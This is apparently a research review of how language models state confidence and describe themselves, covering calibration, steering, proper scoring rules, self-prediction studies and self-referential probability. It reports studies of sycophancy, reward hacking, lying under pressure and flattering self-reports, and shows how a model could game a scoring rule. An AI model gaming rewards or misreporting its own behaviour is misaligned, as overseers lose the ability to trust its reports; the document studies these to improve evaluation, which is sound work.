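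Steering these components against overconfidence improved calibration. On PopQA, the best setting reduced the ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, were smaller (0.281 to 0.188 and 0.171 to 0.074). Llama's Brier score on PopQA was better with weaker steering (0.146) than at the setting with the lowest ECE (0.161). Steering left the answers unchanged, so the stronger setting probably separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Fitting a curve from stated confidence to accuracy gave a lower ECE than steering in all four comparisons. The researchers did not test whether steering still improves calibration when the request is reworded.

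### Nearly unrelated directions

A network's activity at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers, which define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers often find that a quantity, such as stated confidence, rises as the point moves in a particular direction. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) summarises a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction for stated confidence is at right angles to the direction for calibration, which tracks how likely the answer is to be right. Moving the point along one direction therefore doesn't change its position along the other.

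This could explain why a network can contain information about accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out. Cacioli found that a simple classifier trained on Gemma 3 4B's internal activity ranked right trivia answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence.

The low AUROC of stated confidence is better evidence of a faulty readout than the angle between the two directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two quantities with perpendicular directions can also rise and fall together if the activity tends to move along both directions at once.

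### Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (August 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight multiple-choice tasks, the average correlation across individual questions was 0.135, so the two signals are poor substitutes for each other. Stated confidence could still be a readout of an internal signal, because token probability can itself be wrong and a correlation will be low if nearly every number is high.

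The researchers also tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by adding remarks before the question. Some remarks criticised the model ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), some praised it, and some were irrelevant ("Square circles can run faster than triangles"). In a final version, the researchers told the model to make its confidence reflect its token probabilities.

| Addition to the prompt | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
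|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to reflect token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence by two to four points on a percentage scale. If models were simply imitating people, their confidence should fall after criticism, so part of the increase may come from having any extra text in the prompt. The correlation between stated confidence and token probability fell by a third to a half. A remark can therefore change which answers get higher confidence while barely changing the average. The instruction to reflect token probabilities had no statistically significant effect.

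The confidence numbers in the prompt's examples also affected the model's own. When the researchers showed a model two worked examples with the same confidence, its numbers varied less. When an example had a very high confidence, the model mostly wrote 8 to 10. This is fairly direct evidence of imitation, although here the model is imitating the prompt, not people in general.

Both accounts are probably partly right. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 85 plus a tenth of its internal estimate, so that an estimate of 20% produces 87 and one of 90% produces 94. The stated confidence would look stable and rank answers correctly, but a remark that added four points to it would have the same effect as raising the internal estimate by 40 points. The average changes of four to eight points that Meyer and colleagues found after rewording could then hide most of the information in the number.

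### Rewarding honest confidence

The further training that chat models receive after learning to predict text may be part of the problem. In the August 2026 study, models trained to follow instructions had an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for models without that training. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies, can make calibration worse. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, stating an honest confidence does not increase it.

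A developer can also reward the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, so that the model scores highest on average by stating its actual chance of being right.

Many natural-looking rules lack this property. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the penalty is the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model does better by exaggerating its confidence.

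The Brier score squares the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. If a model is right 70% of the time, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while stating 100% still gives 0.30.

The logarithmic rule is also proper. If the stated confidence is c and the chance of being right is p, it gives log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the expected reward is

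p log c + (1 − p) log(1 − c)

The slope of the reward with respect to c is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p, so the reward is highest at c = p.

If training also changes the model's answers, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for a right answer closes this loophole. The reward becomes z − (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model states its true probability of being right, p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

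A proper scoring rule rewards calibration and discrimination directly, but stability only weakly. If stated confidence varies around the right value, the extra penalty equals its variance, which is 0.0037 for the five Canberra numbers in the previous section. Being 20 points too confident adds 0.04, about eleven times as much, so training can reduce the penalty far more by correcting overconfidence than by removing differences between wordings.

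The incentive also applies only to the questions and wordings used in training. Pres and colleagues write that Damani and colleagues trained models this way, and that the models then reported their uncertainty faithfully. That alone doesn't show that the benefit extends to new wordings or subjects, and Lin and colleagues got mixed results from a related kind of training, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

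### Distilling repeated answers into one number

Cacioli tried to use distillation to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply a confidence that would otherwise take ten answers to the same question to estimate. Before this training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57.2% were right.

Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and counted how many were right. The count determined the confidence the model should learn to state, from 5% if none were right to 95% if all ten were. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but unlike agreement among the answers, it requires an answer key.

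Following a plan registered before the experiment, Cacioli trained the model only on the 1,107 questions for which its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers. This removed almost all the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to write 95% for nearly every question. Its AUROC fell, and under the registered decision rule the project should have stopped there.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. As a control, Cacioli trained another version of the model on the same questions with the confidence targets shuffled at random.

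| Training | AUROC, trivia | Accuracy, trivia | AUROC, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 57.2% | 0.535 | 54.2% |
| Registered plan | 0.509 | 49.6% | not reported | not reported |
| All questions | 0.774 | 49.7% | 0.616 | 77.4% |
| Shuffled targets | 0.501 | not reported | 0.523 | 56.1% |

The new version's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better on trivia questions it had not seen in training. Training on shuffled targets did not produce this improvement, which suggests that it came from the confidence targets and not just from practising the format. Calibration probably improved too. Almost all of the stated confidences were either 5% or 95%, and the model was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 18 points, down from roughly 40 before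 training.

But the training also changed the answers, and trivia accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Less than half of the AUROC gain carried over to MMLU, whose questions were not in the training set. The large rise in MMLU accuracy is hard to interpret because the model's replies also changed format. Only 66 of the control's 498 MMLU replies were readable, which further weakens the comparison. The study used one model and one random seed, so the result needs replication.

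Cacioli did not test whether the stated confidence stays the same when the request for it is reworded. Because only two values are in regular use, rewording would usually either leave the confidence unchanged or move it by 90 points. A company could set its cut-off anywhere between 5% and 95% and get almost the same verdicts, but if rewording moved an answer's confidence from one value to the other, its verdict would change at any of those cut-offs.

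### Training for self-consistency

Most training scores each reply separately, so it cannot detect that a model gave the same answer with 72% confidence under one wording of a question and 90% under another. Pres and colleagues propose scoring groups of related replies together. The developer specifies how the replies should relate, and the model loses reward for violating that relationship. They argue that this could reduce many kinds of inconsistency, including changing an answer to suit the user's opinion.

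A simple way to apply consistency training to stated confidence is to ask the model for its confidence in one answer under two wordings, get c₁ and c₂, and add a penalty of λ(c₁ − c₂)², where λ sets the penalty's strength. This requires no answer key, but a model can avoid the penalty completely by stating 95% every time. Pres and colleagues recognise that consistency training can have such degenerate solutions, and recommend combining it with ordinary training objectives.

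A proper scoring rule is a natural partner. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty from two Brier scores and the consistency term is

2p(1 − p) + (c₁ − p)² + (c₂ − p)² + λ(c₁ − c₂)²

This is smallest when c₁ and c₂ both equal p, whatever the strength of the consistency term, so honest reporting is still optimal. The extra term only increases the penalty for instability. If the two numbers differ by 0.2 and average to p, the Brier scores add 0.02 to the penalty, and with λ = 2 the consistency term adds another 0.08.

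It is hard to choose which replies should match. Two paraphrases should produce the same confidence, but a correction from a knowledgeable user is evidence, and a model trained to ignore it would be stable when it should update. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training may make models too rigid, and they cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which it made a model more likely to agree with users.

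Pres and colleagues suggest that training on some kinds of consistency may carry over to others, much as training on some instructions helps models follow new ones. A developer could test this for stated confidence by keeping some wordings and subjects out of the training set, then measuring both stability and AUROC on them. If stability rose while AUROC fell towards 0.5, the model's stated confidence would have become more consistent but less able to separate right answers from wrong ones.

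## Whether models describe themselves consistently and correctly

Users can also ask a model about itself instead of about one answer. They can ask what it is able to do, what state it is in, or how it will behave, for example how often it would give up a right answer if someone disagreed.

Researchers check whether a model describes itself the same way each time, whether the description matches its behavior, and whether it fits that model better than it fits others. A self-assessment can do well on one of these checks and badly on the others. For example, GPT-5.2 gave up about half of its right answers when Saadat and Nemzer asked "Are you sure?", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up very few. If GPT-5.2 always replied that it would never give up a right answer, its self-assessment would be stable but false. If both models replied "about half the time", GPT-5.2 would be correct, but only because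 a general guess about AI models happened to fit it.

### Forecasting success on a task

A model's forecast of its own success, made before it starts a task, is the self-assessment closest to stated confidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) collected such forecasts for command-line tasks, showing the models only the task descriptions. All the models were overconfident on both an easier and a harder set of tasks.

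| Model | Overestimate, easier set | Overestimate, harder set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

The models did lower their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rate fell.

These averages don't show whether a model can tell which tasks it will fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested this on 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The researchers turned reasoning off for this test because a model that reasons at length can solve the task before giving its forecast.

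Seeing the finished work doesn't seem to help AI agents much in judging whether they succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Forecasts made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, although the difference was not always significant. Calibration was best when the researchers told the agents to look for bugs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes training an agent's confidence on whether its tasks eventually succeeded.

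A good forecast may reflect only how hard the task is for any model, so showing self-knowledge requires comparing models, as Kadavath and colleagues did with P(IK).

### Predicting behaviour across many situations

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made this comparison for behaviour. They used nine public evaluations of behaviours including sycophancy (giving way to a user's wrong opinion), reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring to gain points), demographic bias and lying under pressure. They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each one. For sycophancy, a condition is one subject from the MMLU exam, and the rate is how often the model abandons a right answer after the user disagrees.

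The model then predicted its own rate in each condition, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A high correlation means the model predicted higher rates for the subjects on which it gave way more often. A model that predicted the same rate in every condition scored 0. The test covered six small and mid-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down their main claims before scoring the final test conditions.

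The predictions were consistent when repeated. Their split-half reliability, which measures how closely two halves of a set of repeated predictions agree, was between 0.8 and 0.95 (1 is perfect). On PropensityBench, which tests misuse under pressure, every model gave the same denial in every condition.

Changing the wording had a much larger effect. In one check, the researchers added a description of how the test worked, making clear that reward hacking meant picking the wrong answer for points. The average reward-hacking rate that a Gemini model predicted for itself fell from 75% to 0%, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 44% to 8%. Across the evaluations, the description did not make the predictions more accurate, though any change it caused should have been an improvement.

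The predictions also matched behaviour poorly. The table shows their average correlation with the model's measured rates, along with two comparisons. In one, the researchers asked the model about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself. In the other, they replaced the model's predictions with the average of the other models' predictions about themselves.

| What the models saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' self-reports |
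|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself had no advantage over asking about AI agents in general. Showing models their own measured rates in other conditions gave a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same records, so the useful information was in the records, and a different model could use it at least as well.

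The comparison in the last column is slightly unfair, because averaging several models' answers removes noise that a single model's answer still contains. Blandfort and Pawar also compared single models with each other, on a slightly different set of cases. A model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models'. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and state it in the first person.

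This conclusion is only interesting where models differ, since otherwise there is nothing specific to know. The researchers estimated how much of a model's behaviour was its own as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the measurable variation is specific to the model. The estimate was about 4% for accuracy on exam subjects, where models largely find the same subjects hard, and about 97% for a test of whether agents follow company-style policies while using tools.

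The policy test is weaker evidence than the 97% suggests. Models saw only the opening of each interaction, and may have failed because long interactions are hard to forecast. The demographic bias test is stronger evidence. About three quarters of the variation was specific to the model, and the questions contained all the relevant information, yet the correlation was 0.26 whether the researchers asked about the model or about AI agents in general. The bias and sycophancy tests did show a small sign of self-knowledge, because a model's predictions added a little to what could be predicted from other models' behaviour (partial correlations of 0.15 and 0.21), although careful reading of the questions could also produce this.

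The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When asked "would you?", models often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and predicted a rate of exactly zero, whereas they answered the general question by estimating a frequency.

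Frontier models described themselves about as well as smaller models did. Their correlation was 0.02 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which does not rule out a modest improvement.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar result with a personality questionnaire. Across the 25 models, self-rated talkativeness had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words written. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.47. Disagreement among raters can't explain the weak correlation, because counting words requires no human judgement.

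### Predicting a single reply

Earlier research had reached a more favourable conclusion. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict simple properties of their own replies without writing out any reasoning. For example, if a model would continue a list of animals with "bear", it should predict "e" as the second letter of its reply.

After training on 30,000 examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own replies better than Llama did, at 49.4% against 36.6%. Training GPT-4o on more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour barely improved its predictions. Binder and colleagues took these results as evidence of introspection, meaning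 that a model has access to facts about itself that its training data does not contain.

The same paper found that models could not predict properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, and had no advantage over other models in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer under questioning with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's changes with 76.5% accuracy. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) likewise found no such advantage in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their replies.

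Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested introspection without any special training. They gave models four tasks, again without written reasoning:

- predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the model's own reply
- predict which option the model would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- identify which of five similar questions had produced one of its replies
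- write clues from which a fresh copy of the same model could guess a secret word

On average, models did better with their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). The clue task contributes little to this difference, because nearly every model scored above 90% on it. The task also doesn't require self-knowledge. Two copies of a model make the same word associations, so the clues would work even if the model had no information about its own associations.

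The results on ethical dilemmas are harder to dismiss. When Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict its eventual choice, its predictions were closer to what it chose after reasoning than its immediate answers were. They interpret this as access to the model's later behaviour. But being asked to predict may have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully, as reasoning would. Their study of a Qwen model's network also suggests this, since the model's attention spread more widely over the text when it was predicting.

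Predicting one's next word is a different task from knowing one's habits, so the conflict with *Strangers to Themselves* is smaller than it looks. A model can predict the second letter of its reply by starting to compute the reply, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. Another model would compute a different reply, which explains a model's advantage in predicting itself. Blandfort and Pawar found traces of the same process when they asked models to predict the exam scores of other, named models. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own scores (0.28) better than the scores of the model it was asked about (0.21).

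There is also direct evidence that a network contains information about a reply before writing it. Ashok and May (*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, 2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity after it had read a prompt. On three sets of prompts, the classifiers confidently predicted whether the model would answer or refuse in at least 15%, 44% and 83% of cases, and more than 90% of these predictions were right. The classifiers did worse on longer replies. A rate across hundreds of situations is harder to predict, since no single reply contains it.

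### When training changes the behaviour it describes

A developer could try to teach models about their own habits. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. They chose a fairly obscure habit, namely how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". Each training example showed several questions and asked how many out of 100 similar ones the model would answer with "yes". The label was the model's own measured rate.

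The researchers then tested the models' predictions on 40 unfamiliar categories of question. They also measured the habit again, because training might have changed it.

| Model | Change in the habit | Match before training | Match with new behaviour | Match with old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 points | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 points | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
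| Gemma-4-31B | 5 points | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4 points | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

All four models became better at predicting this habit, but the training also changed the habit, by a lot in Llama's case. Qwen's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the records from before training but only 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards, so a developer who checked them against the old records would overestimate their accuracy. For Llama, the old records would make the predictions look worse than they are. Blandfort and Pawar stress the risk of overestimating accuracy, but to avoid either error a developer has to measure the behaviour again after training.

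Training the model on the new measurements could change its behaviour again. The process ends only if the model's description comes to match its behaviour, which is why Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. Gemma's description nearly matched after one round, because its behaviour had barely changed.

The models also learned only narrow skills. After training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour on the demographic bias test was 0.41 higher, but 0.12 of that gain came from its behaviour becoming more like other models'. No model improved consistently on sycophancy or exam accuracy. When the researchers repeated Binder and colleagues' kind of training, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

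Asking a model about itself can affect what it does next. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared questioning models about themselves and testing their behaviour in the same session with doing the two in separate sessions. Several models almost never gave way to the user in the shared session, but gave way 75% to 100% of the time in separate ones. A developer who asked and tested in one conversation could therefore find that a model's description of itself matched its behaviour, even though the two would not match in ordinary use.

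### Reports of experience

Questions about a model's state are harder to test because there is often nothing to compare the reply with. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, studied when models claim to have experiences. Their induction prompt told the model to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. After it replied, they asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any.

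With the induction prompt, five of the seven models reported an experience in all 50 trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66%. Six of the models almost never reported one when the researchers left the prompt out or replaced it with a request to write about Roman history or to generate ideas about consciousness. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which reported an experience in every trial when given no induction prompt.

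The same final question can get opposite replies depending on what came before it. This need not be a fault, because a report of a state should change if the state changes, and Berg and colleagues suggest that the prompt does put the model in a different state. But the model may instead be inferring what kind of reply the prompt invites and giving it. Denials of consciousness also depend on the prompt. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that they reached 92% when the prompt had already said the model had no inner life.

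In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) measured how much such reports vary when the same question is repeated. They asked a Gemini model twelve questions, 30 times each, in a new conversation every time. Four questions were about the model's experience and followed the induction prompt from Berg and colleagues. Four were open philosophical questions, such as whether free will exists. The last four had checkable answers, such as a proof that the square root of two is irrational.

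A language model reduced each reply to a short claim. For the experience and philosophy questions, this was a stance (affirms, denies, uncertain or depends) with a brief reason. Another program turned each claim into a list of numbers, v, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Thirty replies make 435 pairs, and the instability of a question is

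1 − average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all 435 pairs

| Type of question | Average instability | Range over the four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, after the induction prompt | 0.343 | 0.295–0.384 |
| Open philosophical question | 0.192 | 0.181–0.197 |
| Checkable question | 0.105 | 0.063–0.187 |

Reports of experience varied most. The lack of a checkable answer can't fully explain this, because the philosophical questions lack one too. But only the experience questions followed the induction prompt, so the extra variation could come from the subject or from an odd opening turn that leads each conversation somewhere different. Asking about free will after the same prompt would help separate the two. The study also used only one model family, one temperature (0.7) and four questions of each type.

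The measure itself is a larger problem, because replies with similar wording can make different claims. "Affirms, because attention is present" and "denies, because attention is not experience" share much of their wording but contradict each other. Two replies can also agree but give different reasons. The model answered all four checkable questions correctly in all 30 trials, yet the one about a piece of code had an instability of 0.187, about the same as the question about free will. A model can therefore score near 0.19 while reaching the same conclusion every time. Counting how many of the 30 replies affirmed an experience would have been more direct, but Balani and Panda do not give that count.

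Berg and colleagues had used a similar measure and seemingly found the opposite. They asked models for five adjectives describing their current state, and the replies were more similar on average after the induction prompt (0.657) than in the three comparison conditions (0.587 to 0.628). A similarity of 0.657 is an instability of 0.343, the lowest in their study. Balani and Panda found the same instability for reports of experience, but it was the highest in theirs. The two studies compared different texts using different programs, so such scores mean little except when compared with others from the same experiment.

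When researchers have been able to compare models' reports of their own states with something else, the reports have not been very specific to the model. *Don't Ask* (2026) had models rate their own state, the state of "the assistant" and the user's state at the same point in a conversation. Models' ratings of themselves were associated almost as strongly with their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as with their ratings of the assistant (0.31 to 0.44), although the model is the assistant. A model's temperature setting is one of the few states with a known true value. Earlier research described in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) found that models' reports of their temperature follow the style of the text they have just written, and that another model can infer the temperature equally well from the same text.

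### Why one study finds stable self-reports and another doesn't

Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-reports stay much the same when repeated, while Balani and Panda found that they vary a lot. Both can be true of the same model because the two studies asked for different things. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a number, such as how often the model would give way to a user, and many models readily answer that they never would. Balani and Panda asked for a free description of an experience, which a model can word in many ways.

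They also measured different things. Split-half reliability is a correlation, so it can be high even when the exact numbers change. Averaging also raises it. If single predictions from two runs correlate at 0.5, averages of five predictions correlate at 5 × 0.5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 0.83. The instability score compares individual replies without averaging, and it counts every change of reason or wording that remains after each reply is reduced to a short claim.

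## Questions whose truth depends on the confidence reported

A model's description of its own behaviour may become wrong if the behaviour later changes. If a question is circular, the reply itself determines whether the claim is true, as when a model is asked for the probability that the number it is about to state will be below 50%.

Philosophers study an idealised version of this question. An agent has to assign a probability to the following sentence, π:

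The probability of π is less than 1/2.

In π, "the probability" means the agent's own probability. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, calls π the Probabilistic Liar, after the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". Any single number the agent reports for π is wrong, however much the agent knows, so π is a natural case for checking whether giving an interval or no answer works better.

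### Deriving the contradiction

The contradiction needs four assumptions:

- Meaning: π is a proper sentence, and the agent is certain that π is true exactly when the agent's probability for π is below 1/2.
- A single number: the agent gives π one exact probability, r.
- Self-knowledge: if r is below 1/2, the agent is certain that it is, and if r is 1/2 or more, the agent is certain of that.
- Coherence: the agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so two claims that the agent is certain are equivalent have the same probability.

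Suppose r is below 1/2. By self-knowledge, the agent gives probability 1 to the claim that r is below 1/2. That claim is equivalent to π, so by coherence the agent also gives π probability 1. Then r is 1, which contradicts the assumption.

Now suppose r is 1/2 or more. By self-knowledge, the agent gives probability 0 to the claim that r is below 1/2, so by coherence it also gives π probability 0. But then r is 0, which contradicts the supposition. Both cases lead to contradictions, so at least one of the four assumptions must be false.

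Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, prove that a contradiction follows even if the agent has self-knowledge only about its certainties. They use a sentence λ, "λ does not have probability 1", and an agent that gives probability 1 to everything it can prove. If λ had probability 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain that λ is false. It cannot be certain of both λ and its negation, so λ does not have probability 1. But this conclusion is λ itself, so the agent has proved λ and must give it probability 1.

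The proof works only if the agent may use the principle of self-knowledge in its own proofs. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the principle could still be true of an agent that was not certain of it. They also show that an agent can satisfy the reverse principle without contradiction: whenever it is certain that it is certain of something, it is certain of that thing.

When a language model writes its confidence as a number, anyone can read it, so the contradiction doesn't depend on whether the model has access to its own probabilities. But the claim is then about the written number, not about any estimate inside the network. The model's internal estimate could give a 100% chance that it will write "50%", and therefore a 0% chance that the claim is true, without contradiction. But the model couldn't report that second estimate accurately, because writing "0%" would make the claim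 true.

### The most accurate report is still wrong

Some wrong reports are closer to the truth than others. The table gives the Brier score for several replies to the question of whether the stated number will be below 50%.

| Number stated | The claim is | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | true | 1.00 |
| 30% | true | 0.49 |
| 49% | true | 0.26 |
| 50% | false | 0.25 |
| 70% | false | 0.49 |
| 100% | false | 1.00 |

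If the reported confidence r is below 0.5, the claim is true and the score is (1 − r)², which is always more than 0.25. If r is 0.5 or more, the claim is false and the score is r², which is lowest at r = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The best report is therefore 50%, even though it makes the claim false.

This result supports an argument against coherence. Suppose the agent must also report a probability for the opposite of π. If it gives π a probability of 0.5, π is false, so the opposite is true and the most accurate report for it is 1. The two scores add up to 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. A coherent agent that gives π 0.5 must also give the opposite 0.5, for a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and no other coherent pair does better. The most accurate agent therefore gives two contradictory claims probabilities that add up to 1.5.

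*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) summarises work from 2013 and 2014 in which the philosopher Michael Caie questioned whether rational agents must be coherent, because coherence conflicts with self-knowledge over π. Philosophers usually defend coherence by arguing that incoherent agents are less accurate than they could be, are poorly calibrated, or accept bets that are sure to lose money. Caie argued that all three arguments need modifying when an agent's probabilities can affect what is true, and that the modified versions no longer support coherence.

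The main question is whether accuracy should count in an agent's favour when the agent achieves it by influencing the facts. In ordinary forecasting, the forecast does not affect the weather, so a forecaster can improve its score only by following the evidence. With π, the agent improves its score by choosing which fact to bring about. Someone who thinks probabilities should reflect evidence can accept the arithmetic above and still deny that 0.5 and 1 are the rational probabilities.

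### Circular questions with no, one or several correct answers

Some circular questions are less bad than π. Let f(r) be the probability that a claim is true if the model reports r. Counting its own effect, a report r is correct if f(r) = r, that is, if r is a fixed point of f.

For π, f(r) is 1 when r is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so there is no fixed point. A question that doesn't look like a paradox can also lack one. Suppose the company with the 0.8 cut-off has an answer with a 70% chance of being right, which its human checker would raise to 95%. The company asks the model how likely the published answer is to be right. If the model reports 70%, the checker reads the answer and the chance rises to 95%. If it reports 95%, the company publishes the answer unchecked and the chance stays at 70%. Any other figure is also wrong, because the chance is always either 70% or 95%.

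The claim "You will report at least 50%" has two fixed points, 0% and 100%. Reporting 0% makes the claim false and reporting 100% makes it true, so either report is perfectly accurate. Bowen gives an example with more fixed points, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. James is stuck in the Alps and must jump across a chasm, and his chance of making the jump equals his confidence that he will make it. Every level of confidence is therefore a fixed point. Bowen notes that one could defend any of them as rational, or only the two extremes, which match what happens, or only full confidence, because it guarantees that James succeeds.

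A third kind of question has exactly one fixed point. Suppose a company asks a model how likely a delivery is to be late, and takes more precautions when the number is higher. If the model reports r, the delivery is late with probability 0.8 − 0.5r. Setting this equal to r gives 1.5r = 0.8, so the only fixed point is r ≈ 0.533. If the model reports 53.3%, the company's precautions bring the risk down to 53.3%. In another of Greaves's examples that Bowen discusses, Alice's boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, so her chance of promotion is 1 minus her confidence in getting it, and the only fixed point is 0.5.

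Whether a question has a fixed point depends mostly on whether f jumps. If f changes without jumping as r goes from 0 to 1, there is always at least one fixed point. f(r) cannot be below r at r = 0 or above r at r = 1, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. Questions without a fixed point have a threshold at which a tiny change in the reported confidence makes a large difference to the outcome. Cut-offs create such thresholds, and a company could remove this one by sending answers to the checker at random, with a probability that falls gradually as the stated confidence rises.

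The Brier score stops being a proper scoring rule when the report affects the outcome. The proof that honesty gives the best expected score assumed that the chance of being right stays the same whatever the model states. For the delivery, the expected score is

f(r)(1 − r)² + (1 − f(r))r² = 0.8 − 2.1r + 2r²

This is lowest at r = 0.525, just below the fixed point of 0.533. By slightly understating the risk, the model makes a late delivery a little more likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The incentive is tiny here, but it can be large. In James's case the expected score is r(1 − r), which is 0 at both extremes and highest at 0.5. If a model advising James aimed only to minimize its Brier score, it would do equally well by telling him that he was certain to succeed or certain to fail.

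### When revising the report leads to an answer

One way to look for a fixed point is to start with a guess, work out how likely the claim would be if that guess were reported, and use the result as the next guess. For the delivery question, a first guess of 0.8 leads to 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525. Each guess is half as far from the fixed point, about 0.533, as the one before it, and on the opposite side.

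If f is a straight line with slope b, each revision multiplies the distance from the fixed point by b, so revision converges if b is between −1 and 1. Alice's question has a slope of −1, so her guesses alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although 0.5 would be correct. If she averages her old and new guesses, she reaches 0.5 in one step.

| Question | Fixed points | Revision from 0.3 | Revision from 0.8 |
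|---|---|---|---|
| "You will report below 50%" | none | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … |
| "You will report at least 50%" | 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 1, 1, … |
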